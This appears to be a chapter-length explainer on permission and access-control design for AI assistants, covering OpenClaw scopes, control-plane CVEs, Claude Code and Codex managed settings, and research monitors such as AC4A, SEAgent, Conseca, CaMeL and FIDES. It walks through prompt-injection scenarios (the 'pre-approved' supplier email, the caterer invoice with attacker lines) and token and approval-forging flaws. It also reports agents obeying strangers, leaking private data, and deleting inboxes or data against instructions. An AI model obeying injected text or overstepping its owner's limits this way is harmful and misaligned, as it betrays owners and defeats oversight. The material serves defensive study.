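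Chat accounts need another step, because anyone who knows Mara's number could write to her assistant on WhatsApp. By default, OpenClaw sends an unknown sender a pairing code and ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. The code expires after an hour, and no more than three requests can wait on each channel. Approved accounts go on an allowlist of people who may message the assistant. The code doesn't prove whose account it is, so if Mara's business partner is pairing a phone, she should ask him to read her the code before she approves it.

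OpenClaw withholds its settings and scheduling tools from every sender except the owner, whatever the rest of the configuration permits. Being on the allowlist doesn't make a sender the owner.

Programs and devices that connect to the Gateway also have scopes, which divide the owner's rights into parts. The main ones are:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read | View status, logs and conversations |
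| Write | Send messages and use tools (includes read) |
| Approvals | Answer requests to run commands or use plugins |
| Pairing | Manage connected devices |
| Admin | Change settings and install updates (includes all other scopes) |

If Mara gave her phone only the write scope, a thief could use her assistant within its current policy but couldn't add a fourth recipient. The thief could type a settings command into the chat, but OpenClaw requires the admin scope for that command as well as the write scope for sending the message.

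Nobody can approve a device for a scope they don't hold themselves. If device *d*₁ approves *d*₂, which approves *d*₃, and so on, then

scopes(*d*ₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ scopes(*d*₂) ⊆ scopes(*d*₁)

so no chain of approvals that starts without the admin scope can end with it. The first administrator has to come from somewhere else. In OpenClaw, a command on the Gateway's own computer issues a short-lived, single-use credential for full owner access. Whoever controls that computer is therefore the owner in practice, and OpenClaw advises treating anyone who can modify the Gateway's files as a trusted operator.

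Scopes also give no protection when programs log in with the Gateway's shared token or password. On several of its interfaces, OpenClaw gives any program with that secret the full default set of scopes, even if it asks for fewer.

### What a login says about forwarded text

Suppose Mara logs in with her own device, pastes in the supplier's email and writes, "Can you deal with this?" The login shows that Mara sent the message, but not that she wrote the line about the "pre-approved" address or even read it.

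OpenClaw separates who may trigger the assistant from what text reaches the model. An allowlist controls who may trigger it. By default, a permitted sender's message can bring in quoted replies, earlier messages in the thread and forwarded material, whoever wrote them. An owner can limit this extra material to text from people on the allowlist. This keeps out a stranger's earlier messages in a group chat, but not a stranger's words that Mara has pasted into her own message.

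Authenticating an email doesn't give it authority over Mara's policy either, even if her tax adviser really wrote it. If the host software could prove that a message came from the adviser's account, the adviser might still be forwarding something from a client, or a thief might be using the account. Authentication could at most make the message better evidence for a choice Mara has already left open, such as which address the adviser uses.

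Host software should therefore accept policy changes only through actions that forwarded text can't trigger, such as pressing a button on a settings page. If it searches the owner's messages for sentences that sound like permission, it will sometimes pick out a sentence that a stranger wrote and the owner only forwarded.

### Strangers who simply asked

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model has to decide whom to obey. They used OpenClaw to run six assistants on isolated virtual machines, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. The assistants had email accounts, long-term memory, unrestricted command-line access, and a Discord server where people other than their owners could talk to them. The host software loaded information about each owner into the model's context from text files that the assistants could edit.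 Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the assistants fail.

Many of the failures took very little skill to cause. Two assistants, Mira and Doug, ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who didn't own them. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for another stranger, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process. When a non-owner claimed to be short of time, a third assistant, Ash, gave him a list of 124 emails with senders and subjects, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

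The assistants' refusals depended more on how suspicious a request looked than on who made it. For example, they declined to hand over their configuration files. Jarvis, which managed a fictional owner's mailbox, refused a direct request for the social security number in an email. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the social security number, bank details and medical information. He had introduced himself by mentioning the owner's name and saying that his team would be writing to the assistant about a project, neither of which was evidence that the owner had agreed to anything.

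Ash also asked the wrong person for approval. A non-owner had told it a secret by email and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it proposed wiping its local email setup, and checked again before going ahead. The non-owner said yes both times. Asking twice doesn't protect the owner if the host software doesn't control who can answer. The owner had to reinstall the email software, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

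One of the eleven case studies concerns people impersonating an owner, and Shapira and colleagues list identity spoofing among the vulnerabilities they found. They warn that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority". Discord users choose their own display names, but the service assigns each account a fixed number. Host software can compare that number with a stored one before the message reaches the model. A model that receives only a name and a familiar tone can't make that comparison.

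The study doesn't estimate how often such failures occur, because the researchers were looking for examples. Newer models may also refuse more of these requests. But the basic result is to be expected. According to OpenClaw's own documentation, if several untrusted people can message an assistant that has tools, they share its authority to use them. The assistants had no restrictions on their tools, so a stranger who could start a conversation could use the owner's files and email if the model complied.

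### Three flaws in the control plane

An attacker who can reach the control plane doesn't need to manipulate the model. In early 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed three flaws that show different ways host software can wrongly identify someone else as the owner.

In the first, the browser page that owners use to control the Gateway could send the stored owner token to an attacker's server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attacker could then use the token to change the sandbox and tool policies before taking privileged actions. Accepting connections only from the owner's computer didn't prevent this, because the owner's browser opened the connection to the attacker. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

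The page broke the rule that a credential should go only to the server it is meant for. Letting the credential for everyday work also switch off the safeguards was a second mistake, and it is why the damage was so large. Leaking a token with only the write scope would still have been serious, but the owner's limits would have stayed in place. OpenClaw's shared token still has full rights, so an owner gets this protection only by connecting devices or programs with narrower scopes.

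The second flaw, CVE-2026-28473, let a program with the write scope approve the assistant's pending commands, which should have required the approvals scope. The direct route checked for that scope, but NIST (2026), the US standards agency, explains in its vulnerability database that a chat command bypassed the check by reaching the same function through an internal component with greater privileges. This is another case of the confused deputy, and the system should check the rights of whoever made the request, not those of the component that passes it on. Miggo's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* describes the fix in version 2026.2.2, which required the program sending the chat command to have the approvals or admin scope.

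That repair covered one command. The same mistake caused the March flaw in the allowlist command, which OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) records. Miggo's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* describes another case. When a program sent a command into a session linked to an outside messaging service, the Gateway could treat it as a command from that service, so commands reserved for the approvals or admin scope ran with only the write scope. It would be safer to put the check inside the function that records an approval or saves a setting, and to pass that function the original caller's scopes, because developers who add a new chat command would then not have to remember the check.

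The third and simplest flaw was that, before version 2026.2.14, the Gateway failed to remove internal approval fields from requests to run commands on connected computers, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026). A program with a valid login could fill in those fields itself, and the Gateway would treat the command as approved. The supplier's email contains the same kind of claim, that an address is "pre-approved".

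A request must never serve as evidence of its own approval. The host software should discard any field claiming approval that arrives from outside and look up the approval in its own records, much as Lampson's system added the sender's number itself. OpenClaw now follows this rule in a related part of the Gateway. When the assistant asks its user a question, the Gateway uses its own record of the run, rather than identifiers supplied by the caller, to determine which session the question belongs to.

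### Administrator, owner and project

At work, an assistant's policy may combine rules from an employer, the employee and a project folder. Claude Code gives the employer's rules the highest priority. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes settings that an organisation deploys to its developers' machines and that users and projects can't override. For a few settings, a stricter value set by a user or project still applies.

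Below the employer's settings, a project's setting overrides the user's own for ordinary preferences, such as whether to show tips. Anthropic handles permission rules differently, because a downloaded project shouldn't be able to cancel its user's prohibitions. Claude Code combines the rules from every level, then looks for a matching rule that denies the action, then one that requires asking the user, then one that allows it. The first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific.

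Suppose a company's administrator denies all `aws` commands, which control its cloud services. A programmer's own settings and her project's settings both allow `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Claude Code still blocks the command because the administrator's broad prohibition overrides both narrower permissions. The table shows this case and three others.

| Administrator | Programmer | Project | Outcome |
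|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Allow | Allow | Blocked |
| Allow | Deny | Allow | Blocked |
| No rule | Ask | Allow | Claude Code asks the programmer |
| No rule | No rule | Allow | Runs, once the programmer has trusted the folder |

Let *A*, *Q* and *D* be the actions matched by an allow, ask or deny rule at any level. Under these rules, the actions that run without a question are

*A* ∖ (*Q* ∪ *D*)

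Anyone can make this set smaller by adding to *D*. But anyone can also add to *A*, so an administrator's list of allowed commands isn't an upper limit. In the earlier formula *P* = *L* ∩ *M*, the administrator's limit *L* is everything the administrator hasn't denied. An administrator who wants the allowed list to be an upper limit has to turn on a setting that makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's permission rules.

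The order has exceptions. On a computer with no managed settings and no company login, an add-on called a mod can approve an action that a deny rule forbids, so installing one can in effect change the permissions. In the sandbox rules about which files a command may read, an allow rule overrides a deny rule, so users can widen their access, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. Administrators can prevent this with a setting that accepts only their own list of readable paths.

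OpenAI's *Managed configuration* divides an administrator's settings for Codex into requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which users can change during a session. Codex restores the defaults at the next launch. If an administrator turns off network access only in the defaults, a user can turn it back on for the rest of the session.

If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex replaces it with a permitted value and notifies the user. For example, if a company permits only two approval policies and a programmer's own file specifies a third, "never ask", the programmer can keep working, but under a permitted policy. An administrator's command rules can only forbid a command or require a prompt, and the strictest matching rule applies, so these rules can't expand what Codex is allowed to do. Administrators can also list the permission profiles, or named sets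 of permissions, that users may choose. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex then denies every profile missing from the list, including any that future versions add.

### When the administrator's policy doesn't arrive

An administrator's limits have no effect in a session that never receives them. For instance, Anthropic's cloud sessions don't read a policy file on the programmer's computer, so a company that uses those sessions also has to deliver its policy from Anthropic's servers.

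Delivering the policy in two ways can leave part of it unenforced. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. An administrator who sets one harmless preference in the web console could therefore cause Claude Code to ignore a long list of prohibitions in a file on every machine. Claude Code does not warn about this, although its status command lists the skipped sources. Administrators can configure it to combine the sources instead.

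In mid-2026, Codex fetched its cloud requirements on a "best-effort basis". If it had no valid saved copy and couldn't reach the server, it continued without them. It therefore failed open, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice on defaults. A company can reduce the risk by also putting the requirements in a system file on each machine, because Codex uses that file to fill in whatever the cloud policy leaves unset. Claude Code can also start without a fresh copy of the policy. Anthropic offers a setting that makes it exit if it can't fetch one, but a network failure then stops everyone's work.

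The software has to recognise administrators too. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that in its business plans, people with the role of "Owner" or "Primary Owner", who are administrators in the sense used here, can change the policy in the web console. A thief with one of their logins could change the policy for a whole company, so these logins deserve stronger protection than an individual programmer's.

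### An assistant supplied by an employer

If Mara's firm provides her assistant, the firm is the administrator and Mara is the owner within the limits the firm sets. The firm can't tell from her settings alone whether she meant to share a particular invoice, so she still has to make some decisions herself.

*Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's network policy for its own use of Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI, as the employer, decides in advance the cases it can foresee and leaves the rest for approval as they come up.

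An employer can also make nearly all the permission decisions itself. When a company makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's permission rules, it discards employees' prohibitions along with their permissions. An employee who had denied the assistant access to a folder of personal notes would lose that protection unless the company's rules also blocked the folder. Owner-controlled permissions, which protect an owner from strangers, don't protect an employee from the administrator. People are better off handling private business with an assistant that their employer doesn't administer.

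### Several people, one assistant

OpenClaw's developers designed each Gateway for one trusted operator or a group of people who trust one another. By default, all direct messages share one session, so the assistant could reveal to one person what another has told it. An owner can give each sender a separate session, and the command-line setup turns this on unless the owner has already chosen another setting. Separate sessions keep conversations apart, but everyone still uses the same assistant with the same tools.

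For teams, OpenClaw offers named roles that set a maximum for each person. If *G* is the set of scopes that someone's login or device has received and *R* is the maximum for their role, their effective scopes are

*G* ∩ *R*

A colleague whose role permits only reading can only read, even if their laptop has the write scope. A guest role can also require a sandbox, in which case OpenClaw gives each guest a separate working folder. When an administrator changes someone's role, the Gateway immediately closes that person's connections, so a colleague who has lost access can't keep working in an open window. Once roles are in use, the Gateway stops giving reusable device tokens to people who log in under their own names, because those tokens aren't tied to a person and could bypass the role's limit.

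OpenClaw still recommends separate Gateways for people who don't trust one another. Anyone with the general read scope can see diagnostic records for the whole Gateway, and anyone with the write scope can use tools across it.

Somebody has to decide who may widen the policy, even among people who trust one another. Suppose Mara and her business partner can each add recipients alone, and a persuasive email has a 5% chance of deceiving either of them, independently. The chance that at least one of them adds the fourth address is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the host software required both to agree, the chance would fall to 0.05², or 0.25%, though the real figure would probably be higher because one partner may trust the other's judgement. Requiring both would also stop them from adding a new auditor while either was on holiday.

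## Checking every action against the policy

Restricting who may change the policy protects Mara and her partner only if the host software also applies the policy to every tool call. Tool calls and permissions use different terms, so the software must translate one into the other before comparing them.

When the model proposes a call, such as sending an invoice to the tax adviser, the reference monitor checks whether the owner has granted the permissions the call needs. The host software then carries out the call or returns a refusal to the model. The check is easy when the permission is a list of three addresses, but harder for a calendar, where Mara might want to share one month but not the next, or let the assistant add events but not delete them.

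### Subtracting grants from needs

Sharma and Grossman (2026) present a system for such permissions in *AC4A*. They point out that an assistant usually gets access to all of a service or none of it, so an assistant that only needs to add a calendar event can also read and change everything else in the calendar.

AC4A arranges resources as trees. In a calendar, each year contains months and each month contains days. Permission for a year covers everything inside it. The same structure suits folders and files, or a credit card and its transactions. A permission pairs a resource with an action, such as "June 2026, read". Each application defines its own actions, so a calendar might use "read", "create" for adding events, and "write" for changing or deleting them.

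The application also supplies two functions. The permission function takes a call, including its actual values, and returns the permissions that would be sufficient for it. The difference function takes a needed resource and a granted one, and returns the part of the needed resource that the granted one doesn't cover.

The monitor starts with everything the call needs for one action, *R*₀, and subtracts the grants for that action, *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, one at a time:

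*R*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ₋₁ − *H*ᵢ

The minus sign stands for the application's difference function. If nothing remains at the end, the grants cover the need. The monitor repeats this for each action the call involves and allows the call only if nothing remains for any of them.

Suppose Mara asks her assistant to find a time for a meeting between 22 June and 10 July 2026. The model requests the events for those dates. The calendar's permission function rounds up to whole months, so the call needs read access to June and July.

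| | Mara has granted "2026, read" | Mara has granted "June 2026, read" |
|---|---|---|
| Need at the start | June, July | June, July |
| Left after subtracting the grant | nothing | July |
| Result | The call runs | The monitor refuses the call |

After the refusal, AC4A shows the remainder, July, so Mara can see which permission is missing. A grant to create events in July wouldn't help, because it covers a different action.

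Rounding makes the check stricter than necessary. If Mara had granted read access to just those nineteen days, the monitor would still refuse the call, because the check requires access to both months. Sharma and Grossman accept this kind of error. The opposite error is dangerous, and AC4A can't detect it. If a permission function reports that a call needs only January when the call reads events until mid-February, AC4A checks only for January and lets the call through. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these descriptions the system's most significant practical limitation.

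AC4A also works for assistants that use a web browser. A configuration file links parts of a page to permissions, and the software covers any part the assistant has no permission for before the model receives the page. Parts that match no entry in the file stay visible. This is convenient for headings and menus, but it means the browser version fails open. The researchers wrote a file for Microsoft's Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement. If Microsoft redesigned the page, some events might no longer match any entry, and the assistant could read them. For ordinary tool calls, the researchers suggest requiring broad permissions for any call the developer hasn't described, which fails closed.

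### What AC4A showed

Sharma and Grossman tried both versions on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, using the model GPT-5.4-mini. In the game, read permission let the assistant see the record of earlier games but not delete any. The flight booking involved a calendar, the travel service Expedia and a payment wallet. With read access to June, the assistant could look for free days in June, but it couldn't see July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but couldn't book one until the researchers granted permission for that particular flight. After that, it still needed separate permission to read the credit card details.

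The researchers made the forbidden requests to show that the software would refuse them. These case studies show that one set of permissions can govern both tool calls and web pages, but not how often refusals would interrupt an owner's ordinary work.

When AC4A refuses a call, the assistant can ask the owner for permission, look for another way to do the task, or propose the missing permission and wait for the owner to confirm it. In a fourth mode, called YOLO, a language model adds the missing permission itself. Sharma and Grossman describe this mode as "not secure at all" beyond keeping a log. Text that misleads the model can then change the policy, so the control plane is no longer separate from the data plane.

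The AC4A paper calls access control "necessary but insufficient". AC4A can keep an assistant within its permissions, but it can't ensure that the assistant picks the right action or that the owner has granted the right permissions. Permitted data can also leak information. For example, an assistant that may read only this week's events can infer that one of them will happen again next week if it is marked "weekly".

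AC4A also has no conditions on amounts, so a developer who wants to allow purchases under $200 has to define them as a separate resource. Permissions last until the owner removes them, so if Mara lets the assistant change an event on 29 June, it can later use the same permission to delete a different event on that date.

### Following information between calls

AC4A checks each call separately. Mara might be happy for her assistant to read her bank account and send email, but not to email her balance to a supplier. To prevent that, the monitor has to track where information came from.

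Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe a system called SEAgent that does this with labels and a graph. Each tool has five labels, which record:

- what kind of thing it acts on (local, external or physical)
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its results are personal
- whether its results are trustworthy

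Other agents and databases have labels too. As the assistant works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each transfer of information, such as from a tool to an agent. Before each tool call, SEAgent checks the graph for paths that match its rules. Each rule specifies a path, the labels along it, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

One rule blocks sensitive calls that write or execute something if the path leading to them starts at an external source of unchecked content. Another blocks sending email if the path starts at a tool that handles highly sensitive personal data.

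SEAgent starts a new graph for each request, so an old web search doesn't block an unrelated task. If the assistant reuses information from an earlier request, SEAgent restores the arrows for that information.

Ji and colleagues call this mandatory access control. The rules are mandatory for the agents, which can't change them, but users can add to them. When SEAgent prompts a user about a call, the user can answer "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent rule for that exact path. That answer is an amendment, while "Allow once" is closer to an approval.

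No attack from two test collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as the same agent without protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates tools from one another, had a task success rate up to 34% lower and wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless activity in tasks that used several tools. In tests with several cooperating agents, SEAgent achieved goals at a rate up to 10.7% higher and used over 38% fewer tokens.

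The attack result is impressive, but Ji and colleagues wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. It also depends on accurate labels. In these tests, a language model produced the labels and people checked them.

The rule about external content could be a nuisance for Mara. If SEAgent labelled her inbox as an external source of unchecked content and sending mail as a sensitive operation, her assistant couldn't forward an invoice it had just read. Combining the two approaches would suit her better. The monitor would require a grant for every call, as AC4A does, and enforce a few prohibitions on where particular information may go.

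### Where to put the check

Both systems normally treat an action as a tool call, but developers can also put checks closer to the action's effects. Zhou and Zhang compare designs that check tool calls, web requests, running programs and individual files. The service that receives the request, such as a mail provider, can also run its own checks.

| Location of the check | What it can judge | What it misses |
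|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper (code around each tool) | The tool's name and inputs, such as an email's recipient | What the tool does internally, and anything a script does without that tool |
| Network proxy (a program that relays traffic) | Which servers a program contacts and, if the proxy can decrypt the traffic, what it sends | Changes to local files, and the meaning of unfamiliar requests |
| Operating system | Which files, programs and connections a process uses | The meaning of the data, such as who will receive a message |
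| Remote service | The request's effect on the account, whatever route it took | Effects elsewhere, and any limit the owner hasn't registered with the service |

The choice matters most when the assistant has a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. Suppose Mara's assistant had one, and the password to her mail account was in a file the shell could read. The wrapper around the send tool would still accept only her three recipients. But a script could log in to the mail server and write to the fourth address without using the send tool. The wrapper around the shell could examine only the command that starts the script, which reveals little about what the script will do.

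Checks at the other locations help only partly. The operating system could deny the script all network access, but that would also stop legitimate downloads. A proxy could limit the script to approved servers, but Mara's own mail server would have to be one of them. The mail provider can see the recipient, but it doesn't have Mara's list.

The most practical solution is to keep the password away from the shell. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which a separate program holds the credentials and carries out an operation only after checking that the user has authorised it. A script in the shell then can't log in to the mail server, and the program that logs in also checks the recipient.

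Checks at lower levels also depend on correctly identifying the action or file involved. For example, ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests, so it must identify which requests add up to a purchase. A file name can lead to one file when the monitor checks it and a different file when the command runs. ZTAC therefore identifies the actual file before deciding, then checks at the moment of use that the command has reached the same file.

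An assistant like Mara's has a few well-defined tools and no shell, so careful wrappers cover most of what it can do. A programmer's assistant needs the operating system to confine its shell and a separate program to hold the credentials for any online accounts.

### How a correct policy gets lost

A system can break its policy even if each component works correctly. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The software records both the summary and the recipient in its policy, but then issues a mail service credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The service confirms that the credential is genuine and will deliver whatever the agent sends, including a message to Bob. Stricter checks that the credential is genuine wouldn't prevent this, because the credential doesn't include the policy's limits on content and recipient.

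Zhou and Zhang give a condition that rules this out. Everything the controls would let happen must be something the approved policy allows:

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

- *P* is the approved policy as the software records it. (Earlier formulas used *P* for the set of permitted actions.)
- *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that put the policy into practice.
- ℰ(*M*(*P*)) is the set of all effects those controls would let through.
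- α translates those effects into the policy's own terms, such as "this summary, to Alice".
- ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows.

In the example, the controls would let through a message to Bob, which is outside ⟦*P*⟧. The condition therefore fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. The condition is stricter than a test that covers only the agent's actions, because an agent can complete a run successfully without using a dangerous permission it has. The condition doesn't require the controls to let through everything the policy allows, so software that blocks too much still satisfies it, even though it prevents some useful work.

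A program can check the condition automatically only if the policy and the descriptions of what tools do are written in a sufficiently simple formal language. As in Wei and Xiong's proof, those descriptions must also be complete, and no effect may bypass the controls. Complete descriptions are hard to get for an online service because outsiders usually can't inspect its code. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the resources a tool may use, the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make elsewhere. If a tool began forwarding data to another company, its contract would have to change even if its name and inputs stayed the same. The host software could then check whether the owner's grant still covered the tool.

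A password usually lets an assistant do whatever its owner can do after logging in. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. Bank of America has urged customers never to share their username and password with an outside service, including an AI tool, according to Slashdot's *Bank of America Kindly Asks That You Don't Share Your Password* (2026). An owner can't use a password to limit an assistant to reading balances. That would require either a read-only credential from the bank or trusted software between the assistant and the bank.

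### Several agents and one limit

An agent can also get around its restrictions by passing a request to another agent. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated home with a search agent from an outside developer and a trusted agent that controlled the locks. The search agent had no permission to unlock the front door, but it could message the lock agent, which unlocked the door when asked. The lock agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A check of only the lock agent's rights would have allowed the call. SEAgent's graph also contains the search agent's message, so a rule can deny the call based on where the request came from.

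Some designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey give each agent a credential that it can narrow but never widen before passing it on. Like OpenClaw's scopes, these credentials prevent an agent from passing on more rights than it has, but they don't limit what the agents do in total. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each also allowed to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but together they buy two items.

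In general, if *n* agents have separate limits *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the most they can spend together is

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ

The delegating agent could divide its allowance so that this sum never exceeds the original limit. That works for money, although one agent may run out while another has some left. It works badly when the limit is a single item, because only one agent can have permission to buy it, even if another finds it first.

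Alternatively, agents can share a record in which each reserves part of the allowance before buying anything, so the others can't use that part. The software must check what is left and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents could each see that one purchase remained and both go ahead.

A single agent can also exceed the limit by retrying, because a purchase may have gone through even if the shop doesn't respond in time. Ordinary software attaches the same identifier to each attempt so the shop can recognise a repeated order. But an AI agent may try a different shop or split the order in two, and the identifiers won't match. Keeping the reservation until the outcome of the first attempt is known prevents the agent from exceeding the limit this way, provided every purchasing tool uses the same record. However, an order with an unknown outcome can then hold up useful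 work for a long time.

Uncertain outcomes also make it harder to revoke a permission. If Mara revokes permission for a purchase after the shop has failed to respond, the host software can block another attempt, but it still has to check with the shop whether the first one succeeded. Cancelling an order already under way requires the shop's cooperation. If the assistant has already emailed a document, revoking its access to the document won't undo the email.

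Overlapping permissions can make revocation less effective than it looks. In AC4A, removing permission to read October's events has no effect if the owner has also granted access to the whole year. VERA, a design for revoking authority between agents, keeps a shared agent available as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This avoids disrupting other people's work, but an owner who wants to cut off an agent completely has to find every chain. A settings page could help by showing what the assistant can still do after each removal.

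### Harm within the permissions

An assistant can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts how Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, posted tech founder and investor Shane Mac's personal bank balances to his company's executive Slack channel. The message appeared under his name and itemised his spending, including septic tank drains for a home gym.

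Cybernews' *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026) reports that Mac had connected the bot to his bank account. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a short Ukrainian news report, attributes the leak to a mix-up of chat names. Neither report mentions an attacker.

The bot evidently had access to both the bank account and Slack, and each could be useful on its own. AC4A would have allowed both calls if Mac had granted both permissions. SEAgent's rule about sensitive personal data wouldn't have stopped the message either, because it covers only email. A rule that restricted bank data to a private channel would have stopped it, but Mac would have had to think of that rule in advance, unless the developer had made it the default.

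More precise permissions could have prevented some other accidents. InternetUA also describes a woman who wanted help finding a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The assistant ordered one without the usual confirmation step. AC4A can treat searching and buying as separate actions, so an assistant with permission only to search would have had to stop before the purchase.

ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports two cases in which AI agents deleted data against their instructions. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's data while the founder, Jeremy Crane, was watching. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. In the other, in February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it.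 In both cases the limit was only an instruction to the model, and the host software didn't enforce it.

Other mistakes are harder to describe in a rule. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that Matt Smith, an investor, received 72 eggs after his assistant put four cartons of 18 in his online shopping cart. Eggs were not on his shopping list, and the assistant gave no reason in its messages for adding them. According to those messages, Smith had checked out the cart himself. A spending limit would probably have allowed the eggs. A rule that allowed only items on the list would have blocked them, but Smith had supplied the list as a photo, so the software would have needed a reliable way to read it.

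## Widening permissions during a task

Smith's assistant needed a limit that appeared only in a photo of his shopping list. Assistants that handle email often have a similar problem, because the permissions they need depend on a message nobody has read yet. *Trident* gives the example of an office worker whose manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email about last week's team offsite. The worker asks the assistant to take care of what the caterer wants, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. The email contains an invoice and a few other requests, so nobody can list the payee, the amount or the necessary messages before reading it.

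In the example, an attacker has added two lines to the email. One gives new bank details for the payment, and the other is a request to send the list of attendees, with their dietary and access needs, to an outside address. Both could pass for ordinary requests from a caterer.

Requests differ in how much the assistant must rely on the content it reads to decide what to do. A request to tell Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late specifies the whole action. The caterer request specifies the sender, the event and the account to pay from, but the assistant has to get the actions from the email. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to find the instructions, and no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what an attacker wrote.

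Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an exact definition. Let *t*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the user's emails, files and other data are *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for every possible *d*:

⋂ *t*(*d*) ≠ ∅

Forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the same two tool calls work whatever the emails contain. Dealing with the caterer's email is data dependent, since the assistant must read the email to know which calls to make. Designers have proposed several ways to grant permissions for such tasks, and the proposals differ mainly in which information can shape the policy.

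### Deciding everything before reading

*Contextual Agent Security*, by the Google researchers Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), describes Conseca, a design that uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as the user's name and known email addresses. It never receives the text of an email. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy.

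For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed mail only from the user, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. It prohibited deletion. Each rule came with a written reason so that a person could review it.

This fits the formula for policy changes as long as strangers can't alter the trusted context. But the prototype also trusted file names, which a stranger can sometimes choose, for instance by naming an attachment.

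In a test with 20 tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their policy model can't predict which actions such a request will need.

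Conseca also checks each action separately, and the model that plans the actions still reads untrusted content. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that an injection could therefore steer that model into a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause damage. They also object to using one language model to protect another. This objection is weaker because the policy model doesn't read the attacker's text, though it can still misjudge what a task requires.

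CaMeL, another design from 2025, keeps the plan fixed during a task, as well as the policy. As *Trident* describes it, one model writes a program from the user's request before reading any data. A separate model extracts values from emails and files as the program runs. If a tool call depends on untrusted data in a way the policy forbids, the host software refuses the call and the run ends.

A stranger has very little influence over such a program. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what tools return. The program could extract an amount from the caterer's invoice, but if the caterer had also asked for something unexpected, it couldn't add a step to handle the request.

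### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues present FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the plan change during the task but restricts what the assistant may do after reading untrusted text. It labels every piece of data to show whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.

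The planner can use a variable without reading it. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, it has a second, isolated model summarise the variable that holds them, then passes the result to the messaging tool. An injection in the emails could spoil the summary but couldn't change the recipient.

The planner needs some information from the caterer's email before it can choose the next action. It can open the variable that holds the email, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential calls such as payments. This is the low-water mark rule from the Biba model, and it has the same drawback, because opening one email stops the assistant from doing most of its work.

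The planner can also ask the isolated model a question with a restricted set of answers, such as yes or no. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can allow an action based on a yes-or-no answer but not one based on free text. However, FIDES doesn't keep a running total across answers, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases, which may give an attacker a lot of control over the plan.

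Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, where it stopped every attack. Under the same policy checks, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. But only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data dependent, so the benchmark provides little evidence about requests like the caterer's.

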